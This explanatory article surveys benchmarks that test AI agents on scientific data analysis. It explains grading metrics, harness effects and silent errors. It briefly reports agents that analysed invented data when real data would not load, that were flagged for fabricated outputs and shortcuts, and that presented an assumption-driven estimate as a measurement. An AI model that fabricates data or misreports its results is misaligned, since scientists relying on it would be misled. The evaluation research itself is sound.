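# Benchmarks that test whether AI can turn research instructions into working data analyses

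## What is being tested when a model turns a research instruction into an analysis?

Data analysis means working out what a set of measurements implies about a research question, usually with a computer program. Since about 2023, researchers have published benchmarks that test whether large language models can do this work. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of marking the answers. In a typical problem, the model receives a request in ordinary English and some data files, then writes and runs a program to produce a number, a table or a figure. A marking script or a second model then checks whether the result is right.

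### From a request to a number

Suppose a doctor gives an analyst a table of hospital patients and asks whether a drug improves recovery. Each row records whether a patient got the drug, how ill they were on arrival, and whether they recovered.

The request doesn't specify exactly what to estimate. "Recovery" could mean leaving hospital within thirty days or the number of days until discharge. The comparison could cover everyone who was prescribed the drug or only those who took it. The analyst has to choose one exact quantity, which statisticians call the estimand. Here it might be the difference between the share of patients who would have recovered by day 30 if everyone had taken the drug and the share who would have if nobody had.

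The next step is to inspect the data. The table has 412 rows for 400 patients because someone entered twelve patients twice, and a clerk used an age of 999 to mean "unknown". In the cleaned data, the drug looks harmful, because 116 of the 200 patients who took it recovered (58%), compared with 144 of the 200 who didn't (72%).

These figures give no reason to think the drug is harmful. The doctors gave it mostly to severely ill patients. Among the severely ill, 80 of 160 recovered with the drug and 16 of 40 without it, or 50% against 40%. Among the mildly ill, 36 of 40 recovered with the drug and 128 of 160 without it, or 90% against 80%. An analyst who compares patients of similar severity finds that the recovery rate is ten percentage points higher with the drug, while one who pools all the patients finds that it is lower. The analyst has to choose between these methods before writing the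 code, running it, checking that the counts add up and reporting the result with its uncertainty. The code for either method is perhaps a dozen lines long, and neither version produces an error message. Much of the difficulty in this field comes from silent errors, which are mistakes that change the result without stopping the program.

Even turning a request into an exact specification is hard enough to study separately. *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (Balis, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this step with 150 requests about the 1000 Genomes collection of human DNA, which the model had to turn into population codes, chromosomes and regions of the genome. Claude Opus 4.6 got every field right for 44% of the requests without help, and for 83% when given short reference documents of the kind a geneticist would write. For requests that named only a topic, such as susceptibility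 to breast cancer, the documents raised the figure from 10% to 87%. Some of this is just lookup, since the answer key required exact coordinates, but a working analysis needs them too.

### What a benchmark task contains

To turn the doctor's question into a benchmark task, the benchmark's developers must add four things to the patient table. The first is a task instruction, which states what to find and what to produce. Here, the instruction is to estimate the difference in 30-day recovery, adjusting for severity, and save it in a file named result.csv. The second is a computing environment, normally an isolated machine with the necessary software installed. The third is a reference program, the developers' own solution, which they usually adapt from a published study's code, as *ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did. The fourth is a grader, which can be a script, a model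 or a list of marking points (a rubric), and which determines whether an output is correct. The grader checks the files that the analysis produces, called its artifacts.

According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the reference program proves that the task can be solved and that the grader accepts a good answer. The guide also says the instruction should be clear enough that two experts working separately would agree on whether an answer passes. The doctor's original wording would fail this test, because one expert might accept the raw comparison and another might insist on the adjustment. An instruction is underspecified if it leaves open a choice that the graded answer depends on.

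In early tests, the model got one prompt and gave one reply. Tests today usually evaluate an agent, a language model that can run code, read files and revise its work over many steps. To do this, the model needs a harness (also called a scaffold), the software that gives it tools, runs its commands and returns the results. The harness also determines how much earlier output stays in the model's input and when the attempt ends. As Anthropic points out, a score therefore measures the model and harness together.

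How much the harness matters is in dispute. In *SciWorkBench*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four models on the same 98 scientific tasks under two harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 47.0 under Claude Code and 32.9 under Codex, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 22.1 under Claude Code and 37.6 under Codex. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) also reports that the direction of the effect changes with the model. It cites a harness whose score on one benchmark rose from 19.1% to 73.4% when engineers replaced a minimal connection to the benchmark with a full one, so part of the effect comes from how the harness is connected to the benchmark.

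Results from software engineering are mixed on how much the harness matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% under one harness and 55.4% under another on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairs to existing programs. But *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes 0.3% of the variance in outcomes to the harness, 2.7% to the model and 32% to the task. In that study the harness mainly affected token use. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task under one harness as under another.

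*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) probably offers the best reconciliation. It measured how closely different harnesses agree when ranking the same models. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the computations of published papers. CORE-Bench is much closer to data analysis, which gives some reason to trust rankings in this field. That reason does not extend to individual scores, so readers need to know which harness produced each one.

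### A ladder of success

An analysis can get part of the way and stop. The table follows the drug example up five rungs.

| Rung | An analysis that gets this far and no further |
|---|---|
| 1. The code looks plausible | The program reads well but refers to a column that the table does not have, and crashes. |
| 2. It runs | The program finishes, prints its answer on the screen and saves no file. |
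| 3. It saves the requested output | The file result.csv exists and contains the raw comparison, a loss of 14 points. |
| 4. The output is correct | The file contains a gain of 10 points, as the reference program does. But the doctors also withheld the drug from the frailest patients, and neither program allows for that. |
| 5. The output answers the scientific question | The analysis deals with frailty as well, or the report explains why these data cannot settle the matter. |

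Two common statistics correspond to rungs three and four of this ladder. The valid execution rate is the share of tasks on which the program runs without error and saves its output where the instruction specified. The success rate is the share on which the output also meets the task's criteria for correctness.

The drops between rungs can be very large. Balis and colleagues describe an experiment by Alam and Roy in which GPT-4o wrote bioinformatics workflows with 93% structural accuracy, but none ran until a person corrected them. Higher up, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in their survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, cite a 2024 ScienceAgentBench result in which the same agent had a valid execution rate of 92.2% and a success rate of 32.4%, counting the best of three attempts. Current agents score higher, but valid execution and success still measure different things. Kong,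 Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *AI for Auto-Research* that code can run perfectly while implementing the wrong algorithm.

Rung five is the hardest to measure because a grader compares an output with what the benchmark's creators considered correct, and they may have overlooked the frail patients. The survey places most of the works it classifies at the level of correctness under given inputs. It treats its own top level, a contribution to science, as a direction for future benchmarks.

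### From single functions to open-ended workflows

The early benchmarks tested much smaller pieces of work. *BioCoder* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2023) combined 1,026 Python functions and 1,243 Java methods from 28 collections of bioinformatics code with 253 exercises from Rosalind, a set of programming problems in biology. The model received a summary of a function, its opening line and the surrounding definitions, and had to write the body. Test software then ran the function on many machine-generated inputs, a technique called fuzz testing. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached about 50%, and smaller models at most 25%.

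For *SciCode*, Tian, Gao and colleagues (2024) asked working scientists for scripts from their own research. The scripts yielded 80 problems in 16 subfields, which the scientists split into 338 subproblems. The model writes one function for each subproblem and then joins the functions into a solution. Some tests compare its numbers with those of the reference solution. Others check the science, for example whether a simulation of the two-dimensional Ising model, a textbook model of a magnet, changes phase at a temperature of about 2.269 in that model's units. In the standard setting, the AI model gets no background notes and has to build on its own earlier functions, including any mistakes in them. A main problem counts as solved only if every function in it passes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, solved 26.0% of the subproblems and 4.6% of the main problems (three out of 65).

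*SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) checked each of SciCode's test problems and found 263 defects, 192 of which caused the grader to reject correct solutions. After the problems were repaired, the scores of twelve recent models rose from 9–27% of main problems to 69–92%, with background notes supplied. Without the notes, three of the stronger models solved 52–66%. The corrected benchmark is therefore close to solved when the notes are supplied, and models' low scores on the original in 2026 were largely due to its defects.

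Both designs also leave out most of what the analyst did with the patient table, such as noticing the duplicate rows. Zhang and colleagues observe in their survey that experts have already divided each SciCode problem into steps, so the model only has to implement them.

Benchmarks of whole programs arrived in 2024. That year, ScienceAgentBench required models to write a complete program file from scratch, and DiscoveryBench graded the hypothesis a model drew from the data. In 2025 and 2026, the tasks expanded to studies and open-ended workflows. The newest example, SciWorkBench (November 2026), divides laboratory analysis into stages that run from a hypothesis and raw data through cleaning, preliminary and deeper analysis, and modelling to a conclusion, with revision along the way. Each of its 98 tasks, selected from 647 candidates, covers one or more of these stages, and the instruction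 describes the scientific situation without prescribing a method. The best pair of agent and model, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 57.38 out of 100, just ahead of Claude Code with Opus 5 at 57.31. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol also did the grading, using rubrics written by experts, so it would be unwise to treat its lead as meaningful.

General rankings have shifted in the same way. In June 2026 SciCode still made up 8% of the Intelligence Index, a composite score for language models from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026). Version 5.0.1 of the index, which the company describes in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, omits SciCode and gives 15% of the weight to Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 tasks that an agent carries out at a computer's command line.

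### Neighbouring abilities

The same index separately tests knowledge of scientific facts, with 3,000 questions that the model answers from memory. This knowledge is easy to confuse with the ability to carry out an analysis, because a model may guess the result from what it already knows. According to the survey, Llama-3 scored almost the same on DiscoveryBench with the data (12.1) as without it (11.5).

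Proposing hypotheses is also a different task from analysis. Reviewers judge an idea's novelty and feasibility before anyone has results, and Kong and colleagues report that promising ideas often look weaker once implemented. An analysis benchmark starts later, with the question and usually the data provided.

The most similar benchmarks test the repair of scientific software. *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents an existing codebase, averaging 80,600 lines, with a fault or a missing capability, and runs hidden tests on the repair. The best agent solved fewer than half of the 119 tasks. Some tasks require scientific reasoning, such as working out why a simulation converges abnormally, but the program already exists and its developers have already chosen the method. In the patient table example, the model has no program to start from, and most of the work is choosing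 the method.

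## How does one of these benchmarks work, from published paper to score?

ScienceAgentBench is a good example because its developers released so much of it, including the reference programs, the marking rules and examples of programs that failed. Chen and colleagues, most of them at Ohio State University, published it in October 2024 and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They built it partly in response to the developers of The AI Scientist, who had reported earlier in 2024 that their system could carry a research project from idea to finished paper. Chen and colleagues argued that an agent that can do this should first be able to handle the separate tasks within a study, such as preparing a dataset, fitting a model or drawing a map. Their benchmark has 102 tasks of about that size.

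### The four parts of a task

One of the tasks uses ClinTox, a public collection of drugs. Each drug has one label for whether the US Food and Drug Administration approved it and another for whether it proved toxic in clinical trials. The agent has to train one model that predicts both labels.

Every task has four parts. The first is the instruction, which is two sentences long for ClinTox. The agent must train a model, then save its predictions for the test set (drugs the model doesn't see during training) in a named file. The instruction doesn't specify the type of model or how accurate it must be. Chen and colleagues kept instructions short to resemble the way scientists make requests.

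The second part is the dataset information, which lists the folders and previews their contents for models that can't open files. The third part is optional and contains knowledge from an expert in the field. For ClinTox, this is a note about the dataset and a suggestion to describe each molecule by its extended-connectivity fingerprint, a row of ones and zeros that records which small groups of atoms it contains. The last part is the reference program, which the agent doesn't see. It trains a neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units on these fingerprints.

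The agent's predictions need a ROC-AUC of at least 0.77 to pass. This is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen toxic drug a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose a model gives two toxic drugs scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless drugs scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It orders five of the six toxic–harmless pairs correctly, so its ROC-AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. ROC-AUC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of toxic drugs that a model correctly flags against the share of harmless drugs that it wrongly flags, for every possible cut-off score. That area equals the share of correctly ordered pairs.

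ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the model halved every probability, its ROC-AUC would stay the same, but a doctor who read the numbers as real risks would be badly misled.

The 0.77 pass mark comes from the reference program, which Chen and colleagues ran five times and which reached at least 0.77 each time. Training a neural network involves random numbers, so the result varies a little between runs. If 0.77 was the lowest of the five results, a sixth run would have had about a one in six chance of falling short. With a pass mark set this way, an agent could therefore fail even if it did exactly what the developers did.

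### From 44 sources to 102 tasks

Nine graduate students collected the tasks. They searched four disciplines (bioinformatics, computational chemistry, geographical information science, and psychology and cognitive neuroscience) for publications whose code and data they could legally reuse. In each publication's code, they looked for a self-contained, reasonably documented example. They gathered the data it needed, revised the code into a reference program, wrote a grading script, and finally wrote the instruction. Adapting a program took at least two and a half to three hours on average.

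The instruction is therefore written after the program it describes. The writer knows which choices the program makes, so they can easily leave some out without noticing that the reader doesn't know them.

The students began with 110 candidate tasks and dropped four that took too long to run or needed a complicated software setup. Nine experts, all senior PhD students or professors, then reviewed the remaining 106. They judged whether each task was realistic and whether its program was a valid solution. They also corrected the wording of the instructions, supplied up to three pieces of knowledge per task and revised the rubrics. The team then rewrote 41 instructions and removed three tasks that the experts considered unrepresentative of their fields. Finally, the students ran one another's programs, refined 29 more tasks and dropped one whose result was too random to reproduce, which left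 102.

Nearly two in five instructions needed changes. Some of these changes were probably only to vocabulary, since the questionnaire included a warning that non-experts had written the instructions and might have misused technical terms. The review was serious, but it wasn't independent, because all nine experts are also co-authors of the paper. It also missed some problems, and *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) lists 12 defects in the benchmark that its authors have since confirmed.

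The sources are also more mixed than Chen and colleagues describe. They refer to 44 peer-reviewed publications, but their list includes a textbook, a dataset on deep-sea corals and at least eight online lessons from Esri, a company that makes mapping software. Eight of the ten bioinformatics sources present software packages. The code that accompanies a software package tends to demonstrate its use on data that suit it. Scientists do run such code, so the tasks are realistic in that sense, but they're probably tidier than the analysis behind a new finding.

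The students found more programs in R, Stata and Matlab, which are common research languages, but used only Python because they all knew it. They also required each program to finish within ten minutes, which excluded much large-scale work. The average reference program is 58.6 lines long.

### What each measure can and cannot detect

The grader starts with a clean computing environment, identifies the packages the agent's program needs, installs them and runs the program. Chen and colleagues then calculate four statistics and, for some programs, add marks from a rubric.

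The valid execution rate detects crashes, missing packages and misnamed output files. It doesn't cover the file's contents, so an empty figure counts as valid. In the 2024 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview both produced valid runs on 94 of the 102 tasks when they could debug their code, but Claude's output was correct on 33 tasks and o1-preview's on 43.

The success rate depends on a separate script for each task. In one task, the agent uses motion-sensor data to work out when a person fell asleep, when they woke and how long they slept, and the script compares these three values with the reference program's. In another, the agent ranks antiviral drugs by how strongly they should bind to a protein of the COVID-19 virus, and its top five must match the reference's top five. For figures, GPT-4o scores the agent's image against the reference image, and the grader averages three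 such scores. The pass mark for a map of gaps in Toronto's fire service is 60.

An agent can pass these tests with any method that gets the right result, which is an advantage when there are several good methods. But the script can only check what the output contains. For example, in a flooding task on the project page of the OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State team behind the benchmark, the agent has to identify areas at risk of flooding, estimate the damage to buildings and save a figure. The reference program calculates the cost of the damage, but the map it draws shows only flood depths and building outlines, so an agent could skip the damage estimate and still produce a matching map. The reference program also appears to match depths to buildings by row number instead of location, which would make its damage estimates wrong without changing the map.

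CodeBERTScore measures how closely the agent's program resembles the reference program. A language model turns each token (a word or symbol in the code) into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding code. The metric compares each token with the most similar token in the other program. The average similarity for the agent's tokens is the precision, P, and the average for the reference's tokens is the recall, R. The score is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which Chen and colleagues report on a scale up to 100. If the program succeeds at its task, they set the score to 100 regardless of how closely it resembles the reference.

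This statistic adds very little. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with debugging averaged 86.4, and Llama 3.1 405B without it averaged 79.4, but most of that gap comes from automatic scores of 100, of which Claude had 33 and Llama had four. The remaining programs, all of which failed, averaged about 79.9 for Claude and 78.6 for Llama. Failed programs from a much stronger system therefore resemble the reference about as closely as those from a weak one. That isn't surprising, because a program that subtracts two columns in the wrong order looks almost identical to a correct one.

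Cost is the average amount paid to the model's provider per task. It's useful for comparing harnesses, but it leaves out the time a scientist would need to check the result, and that time may well be worth more than the provider's charge.

The rubric gives partial credit, so that an agent doesn't get zero for a good analysis with a badly formatted file. It divides a program into five stages: loading the data, processing it, modelling or visualising it, formatting the output and saving the output. GPT-4o drafted each rubric and an expert corrected it. On a task about corals and sponges, for example, the expert gave 15 marks instead of 5 for converting map coordinates into grid positions, and removed the marks for titles and axis labels.

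Unlike the success rate, a rubric can locate a mistake. However, these rubrics follow the reference program line by line. The ClinTox rubric gives 15 of its 80 points for using the same layer size, learning rate and other network settings as the reference. An agent that reached a ROC-AUC of 0.80 with a different type of model would pass the task but lose those points. In 2024 people had to apply the rubrics by hand, and Chen and colleagues left automatic marking to future work. In the newer SciWorkBench, an agent does this marking.

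### The 2024 experiment

Chen and colleagues tested five models: two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, Mistral Large 2, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They added o1-preview for reference, since it reasoned much more before answering and cost over ten times as much as the others.

The benchmark tested models in three ways. With direct prompting, the model writes the program once, without seeing what happens when it runs. OpenHands CodeAct is a full software engineering harness with a Python interpreter, a command line, a web browser and special commands for editing files. Self-debugging is a short loop in which the model writes a complete program, its harness installs the packages and runs the program, and any error messages go back to the model, which writes a new complete program. The loop can stop early if the model produces the same program twice in a row.

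The table gives the success rate followed by the valid execution rate, in per cent, without expert knowledge.

| Model | Direct prompting | OpenHands CodeAct | Self-debugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.9 / 29.4 | 6.9 / 30.4 | 13.7 / 80.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.9 / 35.3 | 5.9 / 52.0 | 14.7 / 78.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 13.7 / 47.1 | 9.8 / 53.9 | 23.5 / 83.3 |
| GPT-4o | 11.8 / 52.9 | 19.6 / 78.4 | 22.6 / 83.3 |
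| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.7 / 51.0 | 21.6 / 87.3 | 32.4 / 92.2 |
| o1-preview | 34.3 / 70.6 | not tested | 42.2 / 92.2 |

These figures are for the best of three attempts at each task, as chosen by the grader's results. A scientist with three different answers wouldn't have those results to choose between them. The average over the three attempts is a better guide to what one attempt would have achieved. It is 22.9% instead of 32.4% for Claude with self-debugging, and 27.1% instead of 42.2% for o1-preview, which reduces o1-preview's lead from 9.8 to 4.2 percentage points.

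Claude's 92.2% and 32.4% correspond to 94 programs that ran and 33 that were correct. So about 35% of the programs that ran were correct, and the rest finished normally but failed the task's test.

With direct prompting, which gives the model no feedback, 52 of Claude's programs ran and 18 were correct. That is 35%, the same share as with self-debugging. Self-debugging nearly doubled the number of correct programs by getting more programs to run, but the programs that ran were no more likely to be correct. This is to be expected, because the loop relies mainly on error messages and a silent error doesn't produce one. Averaged over three attempts, self-debugging did slightly worse on this measure, with 27% of running programs correct compared with 33% for direct prompting.

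### Why the simple loop beat the richer harness

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 11 more tasks with self-debugging than with OpenHands, at a cost of $0.057 per task instead of $0.958. This is surprising because OpenHands gave the model everything self-debugging did and much more.

Much of the trouble came from editing files. In self-debugging, the model rewrites the whole program, but in OpenHands it could change part of a file with special commands, which Claude often got wrong. Chen and colleagues examined 50 of Claude's failed OpenHands runs and found that it had struggled with these commands in 23 of them, especially when the program was long. In one run, Claude found duplicate sections in its file and repeatedly tried to remove them with the editing command before overwriting the file using ordinary Python. Each failed edit used another turn, which added to the cost of the run.

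GPT-4o handled the extra tools better. When it got an error from a function in NeuroKit2, a package for physiological signals, it used the web browser to search the package's documentation. It was also the only model that used the browser to look up more about the expert knowledge. With that knowledge, it did better in OpenHands (27.5%) than with self-debugging (23.5%). Without it, GPT-4o too did better with self-debugging.

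Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have had more training in using such tools. That is a guess, but it fits the pattern, and it means that the result applies to particular models and a particular version of OpenHands and doesn't show that simple harnesses are better in general. Self-debugging continued to do well for at least another year. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 12 models, most of them newer, with both self-debugging and a general-purpose harness, and the eight highest scores all came from self-debugging.

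### What expert knowledge changed

The experts wrote their notes as if for a new graduate student. They could explain a term, quote a package's documentation or suggest a range for a setting, but the questionnaire discouraged them from giving away the solution. The notes vary a lot in how much they reveal. The note for a task on brain signals only defines electroencephalography and names a suitable package. The note for a task on the toxicity of chemicals to aquatic life includes the exact option that the reference program uses to remove one atom at a time from a molecule.

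With the notes, Claude's success rate under self-debugging rose from 32.4% to 34.3%, a gain of two tasks, but its valid execution rate fell from 92.2% to 86.3%, which means six fewer programs ran. The two-task gain could easily be luck, though the average success rate over three attempts rose more clearly, from 22.9% to 27.8%. The fall in valid execution is the more consistent effect. Across the 17 combinations of model and method, the notes lowered valid execution in 14 and raised success in 10.

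Chen and colleagues give two reasons why programs crash more often when the model is given the notes. First, the notes point the model to specialised packages, which it handles less well than the common ones, so it misuses functions or calls ones that don't exist. Second, a model that can't do a task without the notes often writes a simple program that runs but is useless, and a more ambitious program has more ways to crash.

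The antiviral task shows both effects. Without the notes, Claude described each drug by counting how often each of six letters appears in the text of its chemical formula, and trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees) on the counts. It also read the wrong line of a file, so it used the viral protein's name instead of its sequence. The program still ran and saved a ranking. With the notes, which mention neural networks that take a molecule's structure as input, Claude used the same specialised package and the same type of network as the reference program. But the program crashed because it loaded the data with the package's built-in function, which couldn't read the benchmark's files. The developers had altered those files to catch memorised code.

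The first program scores higher on valid execution, but both programs fail on success. Chen and colleagues argue that a scientist would still prefer the second one because it uses a more suitable model and needs less work to finish. That is partly fair, but the second program also sorts the drugs in the wrong order. It converts the binding strengths to a scale on which higher means stronger, then puts the lowest first, so a scientist who fixed only the crash would get a list with the weakest candidates at the top.

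### Where the failed programs went wrong

To find out which part of the work caused the failures, Chen and colleagues marked all 102 of Claude's programs from the self-debugging runs that included expert knowledge. Two people marked each program against its rubric. They could see the reference program but not whether Claude's program had run or passed. The team then converted the marks to a scale of 0 to 100 and averaged them.

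The successful and failed programs differed from the first stage, loading the data. Nearly all the successful ones got full marks for it, while a quarter of the failed ones scored below 50. For processing the data, successful programs mostly scored close to full marks and failed ones mostly between 20 and 50. The difference continued in modelling and visualisation, where the typical successful program scored at least as well as about three quarters of the failed ones. The two groups did not differ in formatting or saving the output, so Claude could evidently follow those instructions even when its analysis was poor.

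This puts much of the trouble early in the analysis, before the choice of a model. But the markers had all helped to build the benchmark, and they sometimes took marks off a valid alternative, such as a random forest where the reference used a neural network. Low marks at a stage also don't prove that the stage caused the failure. Still, the result makes sense, because no later step can correct for using the wrong data.

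Task length also seems to matter. More than three quarters of the tasks that Claude solved have reference programs shorter than the average of 58.6 lines. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a few long programs can raise the average enough that most tasks, solved or not, fall below it.

Chen and colleagues also read 100 of Claude's failed runs, 50 from OpenHands and 50 from self-debugging, without using the rubrics. In 59 of them, the main problem was a program that could run but did the wrong thing. Another 19 had problems with installing or configuring software. These could also lead to errors of analysis, because Claude would use a simpler method in place of a package it couldn't install. When it had trouble loading the real data, it sometimes wrote code to generate fake data and analysed that instead.

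## How can an analysis run without error and still be wrong?

A program stops with an error when it reaches an instruction the computer can't carry out, such as a request for a column that doesn't exist. If the column exists but holds the wrong measurement, the program runs to the end. This is how most of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's programs for ScienceAgentBench could run without error and still be wrong.

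Early tests on bioinformatics workflows, which are chains of existing programs that pass data from one to the next, found some failures that raised errors and others that didn't. Alam and Roy (2025), in *From Prompt to Pipeline*, asked three models to write workflows for Galaxy, a graphical system for biologists who may not program, and for Nextflow, which uses scripts. They compared the results with workflows that the two systems' user communities maintain. The 93% accuracy that Balis and colleagues quote is for GPT-4o's Galaxy workflows, none of which ran unaided. Alam and Roy still conclude that the models already make workflow development easier for novices and experts. A workflow that doesn't run unaided can still help, since a nearly right draft saves time for someone who can repair it.

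A workflow that runs but omits a step is worse than one that won't run, because the mistake is harder to notice. In *Large Language Models to the Rescue* (2023), ChatGPT had to replace one tool with another in existing workflows. One of the four rewritten workflows ran without further changes, but it had lost polyG trimming, a quality-control step that removes false runs of the letter G from the ends of DNA reads. ChatGPT mentioned the missing step but wrongly said that the new tool couldn't do it. A biologist who skipped that explanation would have seen no sign of the problem in the workflow's output.

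### One table, two answers

Here is a smaller and more lopsided version of the hospital's patient table. Half of the 200 patients took the drug, and, as before, the doctors gave it mostly to the severely ill.

| Recovered | Drug | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 9 of 10 (90%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| Severely ill | 36 of 90 (40%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| All patients | 45 of 100 (45%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |

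A script that ignores severity subtracts 75% from 45% and reports that the drug lowers recovery by 30 percentage points. A script that compares patients of similar severity finds a gain of 10 points in each group. To get one figure for everybody, it weights each group by its share of the 200 patients, which is a half:

½ × (90 − 80) + ½ × (40 − 30) = 10 points

Both scripts run. The 30-point loss comes from the mix of patients. If the 100 people who took the drug had recovered at the control group's rates, 8 of the 10 mild cases and 27 of the 90 severe ones would have recovered, for a total of 35, compared with 75 in the control group. The drug group was therefore 40 points behind because its patients were sicker, and the drug made up 10 of those points. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

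The wrong answer also looks more convincing, so an agent that prefers the more definite finding would pick it. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence interval for the pooled difference runs from a loss of 43 points to a loss of 17, which most researchers would call a clear result. The interval for the adjusted difference is wider, from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 28, because the estimate depends heavily on two groups of only ten patients.

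Adjusting for severity can also be wrong. Suppose the doctors had assigned the drug by tossing a coin, and a nurse recorded severity a week after treatment began. Then the drug probably made about 80 patients severely ill. The 30-point loss would be its true effect, and the 10-point gain would be misleading. The table is identical in both cases, so no calculation on it can distinguish them, and the analyst needs to know when the nurse recorded severity.

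### Kinds of silent error

The simplest silent errors involve the wrong file, column or unit. In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) tested CMBAgent, an open-source system of cooperating agents for cosmology. Many of their tasks used CAMB, a program that predicts how much the radiation left over from the Big Bang varies across the sky at different angular scales. By default, CAMB multiplies each value by ℓ(ℓ+1)/2π, where ℓ rises as the scale gets finer, and at ℓ = 1,000 this factor is about 160,000. One task needed the values without the factor, but in most runs CMBAgent left out the setting that turns it off, so its curve was wrong by a factor of about 100,000.

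Smaller mix-ups are harder to spot. In a task on planets outside the solar system, one run reported the logarithm of a planet's mass as 4.94, on a different scale from the other runs. Read as a natural logarithm, 4.94 means 140 times the Earth's mass, close to the published figure of 127, but read as a base-ten logarithm it means 87,000 times, far too heavy for a planet. Balis and colleagues warn of a similar problem in genetics workflows, where a mistaken code for a group of people carries through into the results.

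An analysis can also lose rows. Many statistics packages leave out any row with a missing value and continue running. Suppose the hospital lost track of half of the 54 severely ill patients who took the drug and didn't recover. The package would drop those 27 rows, so the recovery rate among severely ill patients who took the drug would rise from 40% to 57% (36 of 63), and the drug's apparent benefit for the severely ill would increase from 10 percentage points to 27. Joining two tables can also lose rows. If one file gives a patient's number as 0042 and the other as 42, the join finds no match and may discard the patient.

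Sometimes a program calculates correctly but has the wrong estimand, the quantity the analysis is meant to estimate. Another CAMB task asked for a curve showing how well a method removes the distorting effect of gravity at each angular scale. The agent calculated the curve correctly but then averaged it into a single number, which brought its mean score on the task down to 0.02 out of 1. In the hospital, an analyst who wanted to know whether the drug shortens illness could make a similar mistake by averaging the length of stay of only the patients who recovered.

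The drug table illustrates confounding, in which something that affects the outcome also affects who gets the treatment. Selection is a related problem, in which the data cover only some of the people the question is about. If the table contained only patients who came back for a check-up, even a careful comparison within each severity group could be wrong. Reading the code would not reveal either problem.

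An unsuitable method can also run without error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a working program that ranked antiviral drugs by counting letters. Letter counts are almost useless for predicting whether a molecule fits a protein.

Invented data, which Claude sometimes used in ScienceAgentBench, are a more alarming cause because a program that analyses made-up numbers still produces a table or figure in the requested format. *NatureBench* (2026), by Wang, Cheng, Zuo and colleagues, has 90 tasks drawn from papers in Nature-family journals. After each run, a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked for fabricated output and other shortcuts. It rejected 13 of GPT-5.5's 90 runs and none from Claude Opus 4.6 or 4.7. Those counts don't separate fabrication from other shortcuts, and the judge could be biased towards other Claude models.

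Finally, an agent can calculate a number correctly but misstate what it shows. One of Rawat and Flek's tasks used a catalogue of exploding stars to estimate the share of dark energy in the universe and the universe's current expansion rate. The stars' apparent brightness can determine the first but not the second, because a faster expansion would put every star closer to us, and the stars would look the same if they were also intrinsically dimmer. In all four completed runs, the agent got the dark-energy share almost exactly right. It also reported an expansion rate as a measurement, although according to Rawat and Flek the estimate only reflected the agent's initial assumption that the rate was between 50 and 90.

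Rawat and Flek call the expansion rate an unauthorised addition. That seems unfair, because their instruction asked for both the expansion rate and the dark-energy share. The agent's real failure was not warning that its expansion rate had no basis. Rawat and Flek's numerical score covers only the dark-energy share, so the agent still scored 0.97 out of 1 on the task.

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) deliberately produced a similar problem. They gave two agents the same US health survey and told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both had to use defensible methods, and both reached the result they were assigned. The first agent found that symptoms fell by 0.045 points for each 10 nmol/L of vitamin D, with a 95% interval from 0.023 to 0.068. The second found essentially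 no change. These results hardly conflict, although Fa and Culjak present them as conflicting conclusions. In the same units, the second agent's interval runs from a fall of 0.050 points to a rise of 0.060, so it includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was just less precise, and its failure to find a link is easy to misread as evidence that there is none.

### Which kinds are most common?

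The balance between loud and silent failures depends on how capable the system is. Rawat and Flek ran 14 CAMB tasks ten times each on three set-ups, all built on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They scored the agent's CAMB settings and the accuracy of its curve from 0 to 1, then multiplied the two scores. The model on its own produced a valid output in only about 9% of runs, compared with 62% inside CMBAgent's harness without CAMB's documentation. The harness prevented many crashes, but in about 47% of all runs with it, the settings were broadly right and the curve was wrong. About three quarters of the runs that produced a valid output therefore contained this kind of silent error.

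Access to the documentation raised the average score from 0.15 to 0.85. The remaining failures were concentrated in two tasks, the one with the scaling factor and the one with the averaged curve, where the documentation didn't specify the units or the final processing. These rates are out of date for current agents and may understate the problem, because a curve counted as correct if it got at least half marks for accuracy.

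The more recent *NatureBench* gives agents a dataset and a precisely defined prediction task, but not the original paper's method. They have four hours to match the paper's best result. The main measure is the relative gap, g = (agent's score − published score) / published score, with the sign reversed where lower scores are better. A score of 0.88 against a published 0.80 gives g = 0.10. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7, matched or beat the published result on 47.8% of tasks and beat it by more than 10% on 17.8%.

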